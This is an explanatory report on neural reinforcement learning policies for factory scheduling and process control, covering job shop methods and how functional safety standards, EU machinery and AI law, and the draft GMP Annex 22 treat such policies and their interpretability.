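# Black-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Safety-Critical Manufacturing: Interpretability, Transfer and Verification

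## How learned policies schedule and control a factory

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. Manufacturing researchers use it to decide such things as which job a machine should take next, or how far to open a valve in a chemical process. The training produces a policy, a function that takes in the current state of the factory and returns an action. A policy can also be a formula, a decision tree or a short program, all of which people can read. Engineers call a neural policy a black box because nobody can tell from its weights why it returns a given action.

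Much of the research starts from a textbook scheduling problem, the job shop.

### The job shop

A job shop is a set of jobs, each an ordered list of operations on given machines. Under the standard conditions, which Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) give in *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, every operation has a known processing time, a machine handles one operation at a time, and nothing interrupts an operation once it has begun. A schedule assigns a start time to every operation. Its makespan is the time when the last operation finishes, and the usual aim is to minimize it. A "20 × 15" instance has 20 jobs and 15 machines.

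Scheduling is difficult because jobs can be ordered in so many ways. One machine can take six jobs in 720 different orders, so six jobs on six machines allow 720⁶ combinations, about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, although some of these are contradictory and cannot be carried out. The problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. Zhang and colleagues gave OR-Tools, an exact solver from Google, an hour for each of their random instances. It returned an optimal schedule for all of the 10 × 10 instances and for 4% of the 20 × 20 ones.

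Factories therefore often use dispatching rules, simple formulas that rank the waiting operations. Two common ones are shortest processing time first and most work remaining first, which favours the job with the most hours of processing left. These rules can order jobs differently even in a shop with only two. Suppose job A needs machine 1 for 3 hours, then machine 2 for 6, and job B needs machine 1 for 2 hours, then machine 2 for 1.

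| Operation | Machine | Length (hours) | Shortest processing time first | Most work remaining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1 | 3 | hour 2 to 5 | hour 0 to 3 |
| A, second | 2 | 6 | hour 5 to 11 | hour 3 to 9 |
| B, first | 1 | 2 | hour 0 to 2 | hour 3 to 5 |
| B, second | 2 | 1 | hour 2 to 3 | hour 9 to 10 |

The shortest-processing-time rule starts B first because its first operation takes 2 hours and A's takes 3. A's long second operation then can't start until hour 5, so the makespan is 11 hours. The most-work-remaining rule starts A first because A has 9 hours of work left and B has 3. This gives a makespan of 10 hours, the shortest possible.

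A schedule's gap is the percentage by which its makespan exceeds the best known makespan. Here the first rule has a gap of 10% and the second a gap of zero, but this ranking does not always hold. Zhang and colleagues measured gaps on the first two 15 × 15 instances of a benchmark set that E. Taillard published in 1993. Most work remaining had the smaller gap on the first instance (45.1%, against 52.1% for shortest processing time), but the larger gap on the second (56.3% against 37.4%).

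The same rule can produce different results in different studies. On the first of those Taillard instances, Zhang and colleagues report a makespan of 1,872 for shortest processing time, while *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (Lassoued, Gobachew and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,454. The difference probably comes from how each study applies the rule. Zhang and colleagues rank the next operation of every unfinished job, whether or not its machine is free, whereas the simulator of Lassoued and colleagues applies the rule only to moves that the current state of the shop permits. A learned policy reported to beat shortest processing time may therefore have beaten either a strong or a weak version of it.

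Real shops differ from the textbook job shop in several ways, and the main variants have names. In a flexible job shop, an operation can run on any of several machines. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to optimise for job shop scheduling*, point out that this adds routing decisions (which machine a ready operation goes to) to the usual sequencing decisions (which waiting operation an idle machine takes). In a dynamic job shop, jobs arrive unannounced or machines break down while the schedule is running. A dynamic flexible job shop combines the two. All of these variants can still leave out a good deal. Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann (2025), in *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints*, list transport between machines, limited buffer space, setup times and varying processing times among the factors the classical model ignores, and they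 built a simulator that includes them.

### Scheduling as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning requires a problem framed as a Markov decision process. This process consists of states, the actions available in each state, a transition rule that takes a state and an action to the next state, and a numerical reward for each step. A policy maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action.

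In the two-job shop, both jobs are waiting and both machines are free at the start. The available actions are to place the first operation of A or of B. The schedule is complete after four actions. An ordinary dispatching rule is also a policy in this sense, one that gives the top-ranked operation a probability of 1.

A state is Markov if it holds everything relevant to the future, so that how the shop reached it does not matter. In *RESCHED*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that the state of a flexible job shop needs to fix only four things: when each machine becomes available, when the latest scheduled operation of each job finishes, which operations must precede which, and which machines can perform the remaining operations and how long they take on each. They proved that any two partial schedules that agree on these points have the same feasible completions.

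### One neural dispatcher, step by step

Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the design usually called Learning to Dispatch, which picks the operation itself. They cite an earlier deep network that chose among existing rules, so Smit, Zhou and colleagues (2024) are slightly generous when they describe Learning to Dispatch, in *Graph Neural Networks for Job Shop Scheduling Problems*, as the first deep reinforcement learning approach to the job shop.

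The design represents the shop as a disjunctive graph. Each operation is a node, and two dummy nodes mark the start and the end. Directed arcs join consecutive operations of the same job, and undirected arcs join operations that need the same machine. Scheduling the shop means giving every undirected arc a direction without creating a cycle. The two-job shop has two undirected arcs, one for each machine, so it has four possible schedules, with makespans of 10, 11, 12 and 12. The makespan is the length of the longest path through the finished graph. Under shortest processing time, that path runs through the first operation of B and then both operations of A, so the makespan is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

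Each node has two numbers: a flag that is 1 if the operation is already scheduled and 0 if it is not, and a lower bound on the operation's completion time. For a scheduled operation, the bound is its finish time. For an unscheduled one, it is the bound of the preceding operation in the job plus the operation's own processing time, assuming no other job delays it. In the two-job shop, the starting bounds are 3 and 9 for A, and 2 and 3 for B.

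**From graph to vectors.** A graph neural network then computes a list of numbers, a vector, for each node. It does so in rounds:

new vector of a node = MLP(old vector of the node + sum of the old vectors of all nodes with an arc into it)

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain neural network, here with two hidden layers of 64 units. Zhang and colleagues run two rounds, so each operation's vector reflects operations up to two arcs upstream. The network also produces one vector for the whole graph.

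With 20 jobs, every machine contributes 190 undirected arcs, so a 20 × 20 shop has 3,800. To reduce computation, Zhang and colleagues leave these arcs out and add each one only after a decision has fixed its direction. They call the result an approximation. In the two-job shop, for example, neither the arcs nor the numbers on the nodes show before the first decision that A and B both need machine 1.

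Each job has at most one candidate operation, the next one not yet scheduled. For each candidate, another small network takes the operation's vector and the vector of the whole graph and returns a single number, the score. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. If A scored 1.2 and B scored 0.5, A would get a probability of 67% and B 33%. During training, the program picks an operation at random according to these probabilities, so it also tries operations that currently score lower. In use, it picks the operation with the highest score.

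The program then places the chosen operation in the earliest gap on its machine that can hold it, sets the directions of the affected arcs, recalculates the bounds and begins again. A shop with 20 jobs and 20 machines requires 400 such decisions.

**The training signal.** The largest completion bound in the graph is a lower bound on the makespan. The reward for each decision is this bound before the decision minus the bound after it. In the two-job shop, the bound starts at 9. The shortest-processing-time rule schedules both operations of B first, which leaves the bound unchanged. It then has to start A at hour 2, which raises the bound to 11, so the four rewards are 0, 0, −2 and 0. Under the most-work-remaining rule, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1.

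The rewards always add up to the starting bound minus the final makespan. Since the starting bound is fixed, a policy that maximises the total also minimises the makespan. Intermediate rewards without this property can favour worse schedules. Lassoued and colleagues tried several, and with most of them the agent collected more reward while the final makespan got worse. They went back to a single penalty at the end of each schedule.

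The penalty of −2 falls on the third decision, although the mistake was the first, so the learning algorithm has to link rewards to earlier decisions. Zhang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, a network that estimates the total reward to expect. When a run turns out better than the estimate, the update makes its actions more probable, and when it turns out worse, less probable. PPO also limits the incentive to make large changes at once. With the setting Zhang and colleagues chose, moving an action's probability more than 20% from its old value in the favoured direction does not improve the objective further. Training for each problem size ran for 10,000 iterations, with four randomly generated shops in each, and used no examples of good schedules.

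All nodes share the same weights, so the network can process a shop of any size. Zhang and colleagues reported that its schedules were shorter on average than those from four hand-made rules, though still much longer than the best known schedules. They conceded that the design lacks the interpretability of those rules.

### Designs since 2020

Learning to Dispatch is now a historical baseline. For the basic job shop alone, Smit and colleagues list two dozen designs that combine reinforcement learning with graph networks or related architectures. Some change the graph, for example by deleting finished operations, and one treats each machine as a separate agent. Corsini and colleagues instead train without a reward. They sample many schedules for the same shop and train the network to imitate the best of them.

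For flexible job shops, each action pairs an operation with a machine, and the graph commonly gains nodes for the machines. The number of inputs also grew. According to Xiao and colleagues, earlier networks often used more than 20 hand-designed features, and one of them performed no worse after they removed half of its features. Their network, from March 2026, uses four: when an operation can start, when a machine becomes free, how long the operation takes on that machine, and its shortest duration on any machine. It also replaces the graph network with a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, so that information can pass directly between any two operations instead of through a chain of neighbours.

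Most of these networks spend time re-encoding the whole shop after every decision, although one decision changes little. In *CoRS*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-encode the shop only once every few decisions and update just the list of permitted moves in between, which keeps the schedule feasible. The network therefore ranks the moves using slightly old information, which they try to offset with richer descriptions of the instance. Like Xiao and colleagues, they still use the reward from 2020, which is the change in the lower bound.

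Two other designs from early 2026 show that the architecture is far from settled. *Mamba Meets Scheduling* (2026) builds its policy on Mamba, a sequence model designed to use less computation than a Transformer on long inputs. *Learning Memory-Enhanced Improvement Heuristics for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) trains its policy to improve complete schedules rather than build them from scratch.

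### Policies that choose among rules

A learned policy can also choose a dispatching rule, which then selects the operation. Xu and colleagues explain that a fixed list of actions is awkward to define when each action is a waiting operation, because the number of waiting operations changes from one decision to the next, while the number of rules stays the same.

In the 2026 system of Lassoued and colleagues, a network takes the state of the shop as input and selects from a menu of named rules, such as first in, first out and shortest processing time. The selected rule then picks operations for five consecutive steps before the network selects again. In principle, such a policy can always match the best single rule on its menu by selecting that rule every time, but training does not always find a policy that does so. On eight Taillard instances, the policy with five-step commitment averaged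 a makespan of 2,860, against 2,908 for the best single rule on each instance. When the network could switch rules at every step, the average was 2,915, slightly worse than the best single rule.

Lassoued and colleagues present this arrangement as an answer to the black-box problem, but it solves only part of it. When the network selects the "most work remaining" rule, anyone can check that the chosen operation belongs to the job with the most work left. It is still as hard as before to tell why the network selected that rule at that moment. The menu also limits the policy, which can never pick an operation that no rule on the menu would rank first.

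### Policies that set process variables

Material flows continuously through a chemical plant, so there may be no queue of jobs to order. The policy instead controls quantities such as temperature, pressure or flow. The same formalism applies, with the condition of the process as the state and new settings as the action, but the run has no natural end, so makespan has no meaning. The reward must reflect what the operators want from the process, which is often several things at once.

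The best-known industrial case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, uses to purify butadiene. *"A world's first" is now routine*, by the control-system supplier Yokogawa, explains that conventional controllers could not manage two of the column's valves well enough to keep the liquid level constant, protect product quality and save steam, because the weather and other outside conditions kept disturbing the process. Operators set the valves by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. Yokogawa trained a policy on a simulator of the plant to set both valves. Operators first entered its recommendations by hand, and the policy then took direct control. The two companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023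 (Yokogawa, 2023), and it was still running in 2026.

The algorithm used on the Yokkaichi column, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, is reinforcement learning but probably not deep reinforcement learning. A kernel method evaluates a new state by its similarity to states met in training, without a many-layered network. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related algorithm from the same group. It splits a large set of possible control actions into smaller factors and uses a kernel approximation to handle the many measurements a plant produces. The Yokkaichi column is therefore good evidence that a learned policy can run part of a plant, but much weaker evidence that a deep neural network can.

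## Which production decisions are safety-critical, and what approval requires

Whether a policy needs special approval depends mostly on what can happen after it makes a bad choice, and on what else in the plant would stop the damage. A wrong first choice in the two-job shop loses one hour, while a wrong valve setting in a chemical plant could start a fire if nothing else prevented it.

### Safety functions and safety-critical decisions

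A safety function is a function of a machine or plant whose failure can directly raise the risk of harm. Examples include stopping a lathe when someone opens its door and cutting off the steam when a vessel gets too hot. Engineers call many of these protections interlocks.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions built from electronics and software, has a narrower definition, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reproduces. Under this definition, a safety function must be intended to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Harm covers physical injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment.

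A production decision is safety-critical if a wrong choice could injure people or make them ill and no independent safeguard reliably prevents this. A safeguard is independent if it still works when the policy fails. A decision can be safety-critical even if nobody designed it to protect people.

Bad production decisions can hurt workers or the plant's neighbours, a risk that functional safety and machinery law address. Bad decisions can also lead to defective products that harm users. For medicines, that risk falls under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that inspectors enforce in drug factories. Many bad decisions only reduce output, which may be expensive but doesn't harm people or property.

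### Four cases

If a policy in a metal shop releases an order too late, the shop loses output, the customer waits, and the shop may have to pay a penalty. The sequence of jobs does not affect the workers' safety, because the door switch on the lathe works the same way whichever job comes next.

A chemical batch plant is harder to classify. Suppose an intermediate product leaves a reactor and waits in a warm tank until the next vessel is free. It slowly decomposes and gives off heat, so a very long wait could cause a runaway reaction. The policy that orders the batches also determines how long the material waits. A temperature trip, which works independently of the schedule, starts emergency cooling if the tank's contents get too hot. The policy is therefore not the safety function, but it affects how often the plant needs the trip. Engineers call each such occasion a demand.

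Suppose, for illustration, that the trip breaks unnoticed 0.02 times a year and technicians test it annually. On average it will be broken for about half of 0.02 × 1, or 1%, of the time. If the tank overheats once in ten years, it will overheat while the trip is broken about once in 1,000 years. If a new policy shortens the makespan by running more waits close to the limit, and the tank then overheats twice a year, that interval falls to 50 years, although the trip is as reliable as before. If the same policy also schedules maintenance and has the trip tested only every three years, the trip will be broken about 3% of the time and the interval falls to about 17 years.

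An interlock thus makes a scheduler harmless only while the assumptions behind the interlock hold. An engineer who assumed one demand on the interlock every ten years has to revisit that figure when a policy changes the schedule. A better remedy may be a tank with enough passive cooling that no wait can cause a runaway. IEC 61508 ranks such inherently safe design above protective devices and puts warnings to users last.

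Automated vehicles that share aisles with workers typically have a laser scanner that detects a person ahead and triggers the brakes. If a dispatching policy sends too many vehicles down one aisle, it causes queues and extra stops, but the scanner still protects the workers. The policy becomes part of the safety function if it also sets the speed limit near people or the size of the zone that the scanner monitors. Stopping distance grows with speed, so a wrong value for either setting can leave a vehicle too little room to stop, even when the scanner works perfectly.

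On a sterile medicine line, the danger is a contaminated product. A sterile solution must be filled within a limited time because any microbes that got in will multiply. Manufacturers can't test every vial afterwards because the test destroys it. Each decision that affects the wait before filling is therefore safety-critical if the schedule alone enforces the time limit. If separate production software blocks any batch that has passed the limit, a bad schedule wastes the batch but harms nobody.

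ISO/IEC proposes a scale of AI usage levels that fits most of these cases. Level A1 is for AI that can make automated decisions inside a safety system, and A2 is for AI that works inside one without making such decisions, for example in diagnostics. B1 and B2 are for AI used only as a development tool. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and ISO/IEC's example is a technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. Level D is for AI separated enough from the safety function to have no effect on it. The levels in the table come from applying these descriptions to the cases above.

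| Decision | Possible result of a wrong choice | Independent safeguard | Usage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of jobs in a metal shop | Late delivery | Machine guards | D |
| Waiting time of a reactive intermediate | Runaway reaction, if the trip also fails | Temperature trip | C |
| Which vehicle enters a shared aisle | Collision, if the scanner also fails | Scanner and brakes | C |
| Speed limit of a vehicle near people | Collision | None for a wrong limit | A1 |
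| Waiting time of a sterile solution | Contaminated medicine | Software that blocks expired batches, if present | GMP applies instead |

Most schedulers in the research literature belong in the first row, at least as their designers describe them. They minimise makespan, and the state that Xiao and colleagues found sufficient for the flexible job shop includes no information about temperatures or people. A policy with only that state as input can't perform a safety function. It also can't detect when its schedules place more demands on one, so someone else has to check.

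### What the functional safety standards offer

Under IEC 61508, engineers identify the sources of harm, estimate the risks and reduce them until they are tolerable. For a safety function, they must then show that neither random hardware faults nor design mistakes will make it fail too often. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, sets requirements for developing, validating, operating and maintaining the program. It assumes that teams start from a specification and can trace the program back to it.

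A neural policy fits this scheme badly because its developers specify a reward and a simulator, and training determines the behaviour. ISO/IEC notes that the mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 nearly prohibits using artificial intelligence to correct faults, rating it "not recommended" at the three highest of its four safety levels. But that entry gives little guidance on a learned policy that runs a machine, because it is about fault correction.

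ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 to help developers address this gap. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. The second arrangement is by far the easiest to defend for a factory policy, because the engineer can certify the conventional safety function by familiar methods without making any claim about the network.

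The first arrangement has problems beyond its unreadable weights. ISO/IEC points out that training emphasises common situations and can neglect rare but critical ones. If a scheduling policy meets one breakdown in a thousand simulated shifts, handling it well adds little to the total reward. ISO/IEC also lists the lack of a specification written in advance, the limits of test coverage, and drift, meaning change over time in the conditions of use. Continued learning is a further obstacle because the policy's behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested.

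TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives developers information but sets no requirements for certifiers to test against. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to follow it. The British standards body BSI says the international committees for AI and for functional safety are developing the series jointly, with the same scope as TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

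### European machinery law and the AI Act

Two EU laws affect a learned policy inside a machine. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machinery, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, and the recent changes to AI law did not change that date, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*.

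Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers must involve an independent assessment body to certify these products. A policy that only sequences jobs ensures no safety function, so these entries don't cover it. A learned policy that sets a vehicle's protective speed limit is much more likely to be covered.

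The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen networks, whose behaviour is shaped by training but stops changing before the machine reaches the customer. The term could cover anything produced by machine learning, or only systems that keep learning. A manufacturer that wants to avoid the outside assessment has an interest in the second reading.

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by listed EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this product-safety route to high-risk status with effect from 27 July 2026.

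Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction creates such a danger. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as performance optimisation, automation and quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

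The metal-shop scheduler is plainly outside Article 6(1), because it optimises performance and its failure endangers nobody. For the chemical scheduler, the answer depends on whether to judge the policy's failure on the assumption that the interlock works, which Article 6(1b) leaves open. A bad schedule causes only an emergency cooling if the interlock works, but can cause a runaway reaction if it doesn't. The reasonable course is probably to assume that it works, but only up to the demand rate that its designers allowed for. Even then, a scheduler that a company runs on its own server may not be a component of any product on the market, in which case Article 6(1) would not apply to it.

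The trade union federation industriAll Europe objected that the amendments weaken the definition. The objection is partly right, because the preamble to the Omnibus lets the provider determine the intended purpose, and a provider can describe almost any scheduler as an optimiser. But the second alternative depends on the consequences of failure, whatever the provider's description, so the loophole is narrower than industriAll suggests.

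The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires these to reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until machinery standards cover the new requirements, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards made under the AI Act.

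| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to the listed uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to the product-safety route; latest date for the new machinery requirements |

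The product-safety date was originally 2 August 2027. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the move temporarily leaves machinery without equivalent rules for AI in safety functions. It does, but the same requirements will not apply to products still in Section A until August 2028 either. Machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules. Meanwhile, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out, the general health and safety requirements for machinery apply in full, although no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet.

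None of these laws requires a policy that a person can read. Article 13 of the AI Act, one of the provisions the machinery rules must reflect, comes closest. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the companies that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A manufacturer could try to meet that requirement with good instructions and a separate explanation of each output, without changing the network.

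### The draft rules for medicines

The most detailed proposal for factories is a new annex to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines for medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S, according to the Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

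PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft does not explain "direct". A scheduler on a sterile line would seem to qualify if it alone enforces a waiting time, but perhaps not if other software blocks expired batches. The glossary includes reinforcement learning under machine learning, so using it does not by itself exclude a model. The annex covers only models that acquired their function through training, which includes a formula learned from data, even an easily readable one, but not a dispatching rule that a programmer wrote by hand.

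The draft allows critical applications to use only models that are static, meaning they no longer change once in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. It advises against dynamic models, probabilistic models and generative AI in these applications.

Section 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The factory must therefore know how well its current planners or rules perform. The same dispatching rule can do much better or worse depending on how a program applies it, so a factory that measured a new policy against a weak version of its current rule could pass this test without improving on its real practice. Sensible criteria would cover both makespan and waiting time, because a policy might shorten the average makespan while more batches overrun their waiting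 time.

The factory must also describe the input sample space, the data the model will receive, including all common and rare variations. A process expert must take responsibility for the description and approve it before acceptance testing begins. For a scheduler, it would presumably cover the number of jobs and machines, the range of processing times, breakdowns and rush orders. A graph network's ability to process a shop of any size doesn't make every size part of the approved use.

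In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of production incidents. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and a client then used it at a packaging site. Because it looked for words such as "sterile" and didn't find them, it rated every incident low or medium, although some should have been high. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site. This tool was a classifier, but a scheduling policy moved to a new line could also fail without staff noticing.

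The sections on testing fit scheduling less well because they were evidently written for classifiers. The example metrics are for sorting products into "accept" and "reject", and testers are meant to verify the label of each test case. A scheduling decision often has no known correct label, because an exact solver seldom finds a provably optimal schedule for a large shop, even in an hour. A tester would have to compare whole schedules instead.

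The draft also advises against generated test data, for example from generative AI, and calls for a full justification of any use of it. This is a difficulty for scheduling policies, which researchers routinely test on randomly generated shops. A factory could use its own past orders, but these contain few of the rare events that the draft says the test should also cover. It would probably need both real and simulated orders, with a written justification for the simulated ones. Whatever the source, the developers must not have used the test data in training, and staff must record which data they used for each test, when, and how often.

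### Attributions instead of a readable policy

Under Section 8 of the draft, which covers explainability, the system should record during testing which input features contributed to a classification or decision. Where applicable, the factory should use techniques such as SHAP or LIME, which score each input's contribution to an output, or visual aids such as heat maps. Before approving the test results, someone has to review these features to make sure the model relies on relevant ones.

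For the sterile line, a useful record might show that the policy chose a batch mainly because its waiting time was running out. A record showing that the batch's identification number influenced the choice would be a warning, since that number should not matter. These records show the reviewer which inputs had influence but not the rule that connects them to the action, and the draft doesn't require anyone to disclose that rule. Its glossary even describes LIME as a technique for approximating any black-box model.

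A black-box policy can therefore satisfy Section 8 as written. A small decision tree could too, perhaps with less work, because the path through the tree already shows which features decided the case. The draft gives the tree no other advantage. It also requires attributions only during testing, so a factory could comply without storing an explanation for any decision made in daily production.

Section 9 adds that a system that predicts or classifies data should log a confidence score where applicable, and that the factory should consider having it return "undecided" when confidence is very low. The policy's own probabilities are unsuitable for this because they describe only its preference between actions. In the earlier example, the softmax gave job A 67% and job B 33%, but this doesn't mean that A has a 67% chance of being the right choice, and both actions could be bad.

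After the test, approval also requires the factory to put the model and the process around it under change control, watch for drift in the inputs, and consider a new test after any change. If the factory tested the model less thoroughly because a human makes the final decision, it must also monitor the human's performance. In critical cases this may mean reviewing every output. Scheduling a 20 × 20 shop takes 400 dispatching decisions, so a planner would more realistically review the finished schedule than each decision.

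### Three policies under the draft

The same trained network can be run in three ways. In the first, engineers freeze the weights and the program always picks the action with the highest score, as Zhang and colleagues do after training. This policy is static and deterministic, so the draft permits it in critical applications if it passes the tests. Engineers still need a fixed rule for ties. They should also check the hardware, because graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a score. When two actions score almost the same, that can change the choice and every decision after it. Some reinforcement learning programs also rescale their inputs by a running average. If that average keeps updating in the factory, the model is arguably not frozen.

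In the second case, the weights are frozen but the program samples its actions. From the same starting state, it would pick job A about 67% of the time and job B the rest. The draft excludes this policy from critical applications, even if a human signs off on the result. The simplest fix is to always take the top-scored action and test that version, since results from the sampling version don't carry over. Engineers could also fix the seed of the random number generator, so that every run repeats the same draws and identical inputs give identical outputs. It is uncertain whether an inspector would accept this, because the draft has no clause on seeds.

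In the third, the network keeps learning from each day's production. This is the dynamic model that the draft rules out most clearly, for much the same reason that ISO/IEC gives: the policy in use is no longer the one that passed the test. The factory may still learn from its own data by collecting it, retraining a copy of the network outside production, freezing the copy, and treating the replacement as a change that may need a new test. This is slower and uses up independent test data, because a test set becomes less useful each time developers use its results to choose between versions.

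Rules written by a language model are a borderline case. The draft excludes language models from critical applications. If a model writes a scheduling formula once and engineers install it as ordinary code, no language model runs in the factory. The formula is static and deterministic, but it is unclear whether it counts under the annex as a trained model or as conventional software.

### The revision of Annex 22

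The exclusions may change before the annex is final. In February 2026, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments on the annex and expected to publish a final version by the end of the year. Industry associations asked for more flexibility, including permission to use generative AI in critical applications under a risk-based framework. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, described a possible change in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). The drafters were considering judging a model by its effect on patients and products, and by how well the factory can control the risk, rather than by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic.

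EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page lists the questions for the experts, including how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, how a factory should validate a model that keeps changing, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), the speakers on all six topics came from industry and professional associations. Their contributions may have favoured allowing adaptive and probabilistic models, although EMA had also invited academics and regulators.

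If the drafters adopt the risk-based test, both the sampling policy and the learning policy could be allowed in some critical applications, under conditions that nobody has written yet. The frozen, top-scored policy would presumably still be the easiest to approve.

EMA expected the workshop to produce a report. Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a consultation draft in early November 2026. Under the inspectors' work plan, as summarised in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the final text is due to go to the Commission by the end of 2026. Until the Commission adopts the final text, the 2025 draft is not binding, but manufacturers can use it as a guide to what inspectors may ask.

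## What makes a neural policy a black box

The draft annex for medicines would require explanations, the AI Act requires transparency, and machinery law sometimes requires an outside assessment. A policy could meet all three requirements even if people can't follow how it computes its actions. Scheduling papers often use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, which adds to the confusion.

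### Five separate properties

A policy is transparent if reviewers can obtain its weights, its network structure and the code that runs it. (Article 13 of the AI Act instead calls a system transparent if users can interpret its output.) A policy is interpretable if a trained person can read the policy itself and trace by hand, in a reasonable time, how a state leads to an action.

A policy is explainable if a separate method can account for its actions after training and someone can measure how often that account agrees with the policy (its fidelity). It is verified if someone has proved mathematically that it has a specified property in every state of a specified set. It is certified if a responsible body has assessed it against written requirements and accepted it.

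| Property | A policy that has it | What this policy lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Learning to Dispatch, with its code and weights at hand | Interpretability: the weights give no reason for a choice |
| Interpretable | Shortest processing time first | Verification of a maximum wait: a steady stream of short jobs can hold up a long one indefinitely |
| Explainable | A neural dispatcher with SHAP scores for each choice | Interpretability: the scores rank the inputs but omit the rule that connects them to the action |
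| Verified | A neural dispatcher that provably never puts two operations on one machine at once | Certification, if no assessor has examined it |
| Certified | A frozen network that an assessor accepted on its test results | Verification: tests cover a sample of states |

A short proof verifies that the dispatcher in Learning to Dispatch never schedules overlapping operations on a machine. The program places each chosen operation in a gap on its machine long enough to hold it, whatever the network's weights are. The proof therefore also covers a badly trained network, but it guarantees nothing about the makespan.

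A policy can also be interpretable in form but not transparent to its user. For example, a supplier might sell a three-term priority formula inside a locked controller.

### What resists reading in a neural dispatcher

Learning to Dispatch starts with two named numbers for each operation. After two rounds of the graph network, each operation has a vector of learned numbers whose individual entries have no names or units and correspond to nothing on the shop floor. By contrast, the most-work-remaining rule ranks a job by its remaining hours, which anyone can check against the order sheet. The neural policy's calculation is also too large to simply read through, since the links between two hidden layers of 64 units alone have 4,096 weights.

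A job's score also depends on the other jobs. Zhang and colleagues calculate it from the vector of the candidate operation, *h*, and the vector of the whole graph, *g*. The network passes *h* and *g* together through two nonlinear hidden layers, so a change in *g* can change which of two jobs ranks higher. In a plain weighted sum, *w·h + v·g*, it could not, because *g* would add the same amount to every job's score. A longer processing time for job C can therefore reverse the order of jobs A and B, whereas shortest processing time first orders A and B by their own processing times alone.

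Other designs combine information about the jobs even earlier. The network in *Deep Learning for Unrelated-Machines Scheduling* (2025) encodes each job as 16 numbers, which already reflect the other jobs competing for the same machines. This dependence makes the full explanation of a choice very long, though it is not in itself a defect, because the best next job depends on the rest of the shop.

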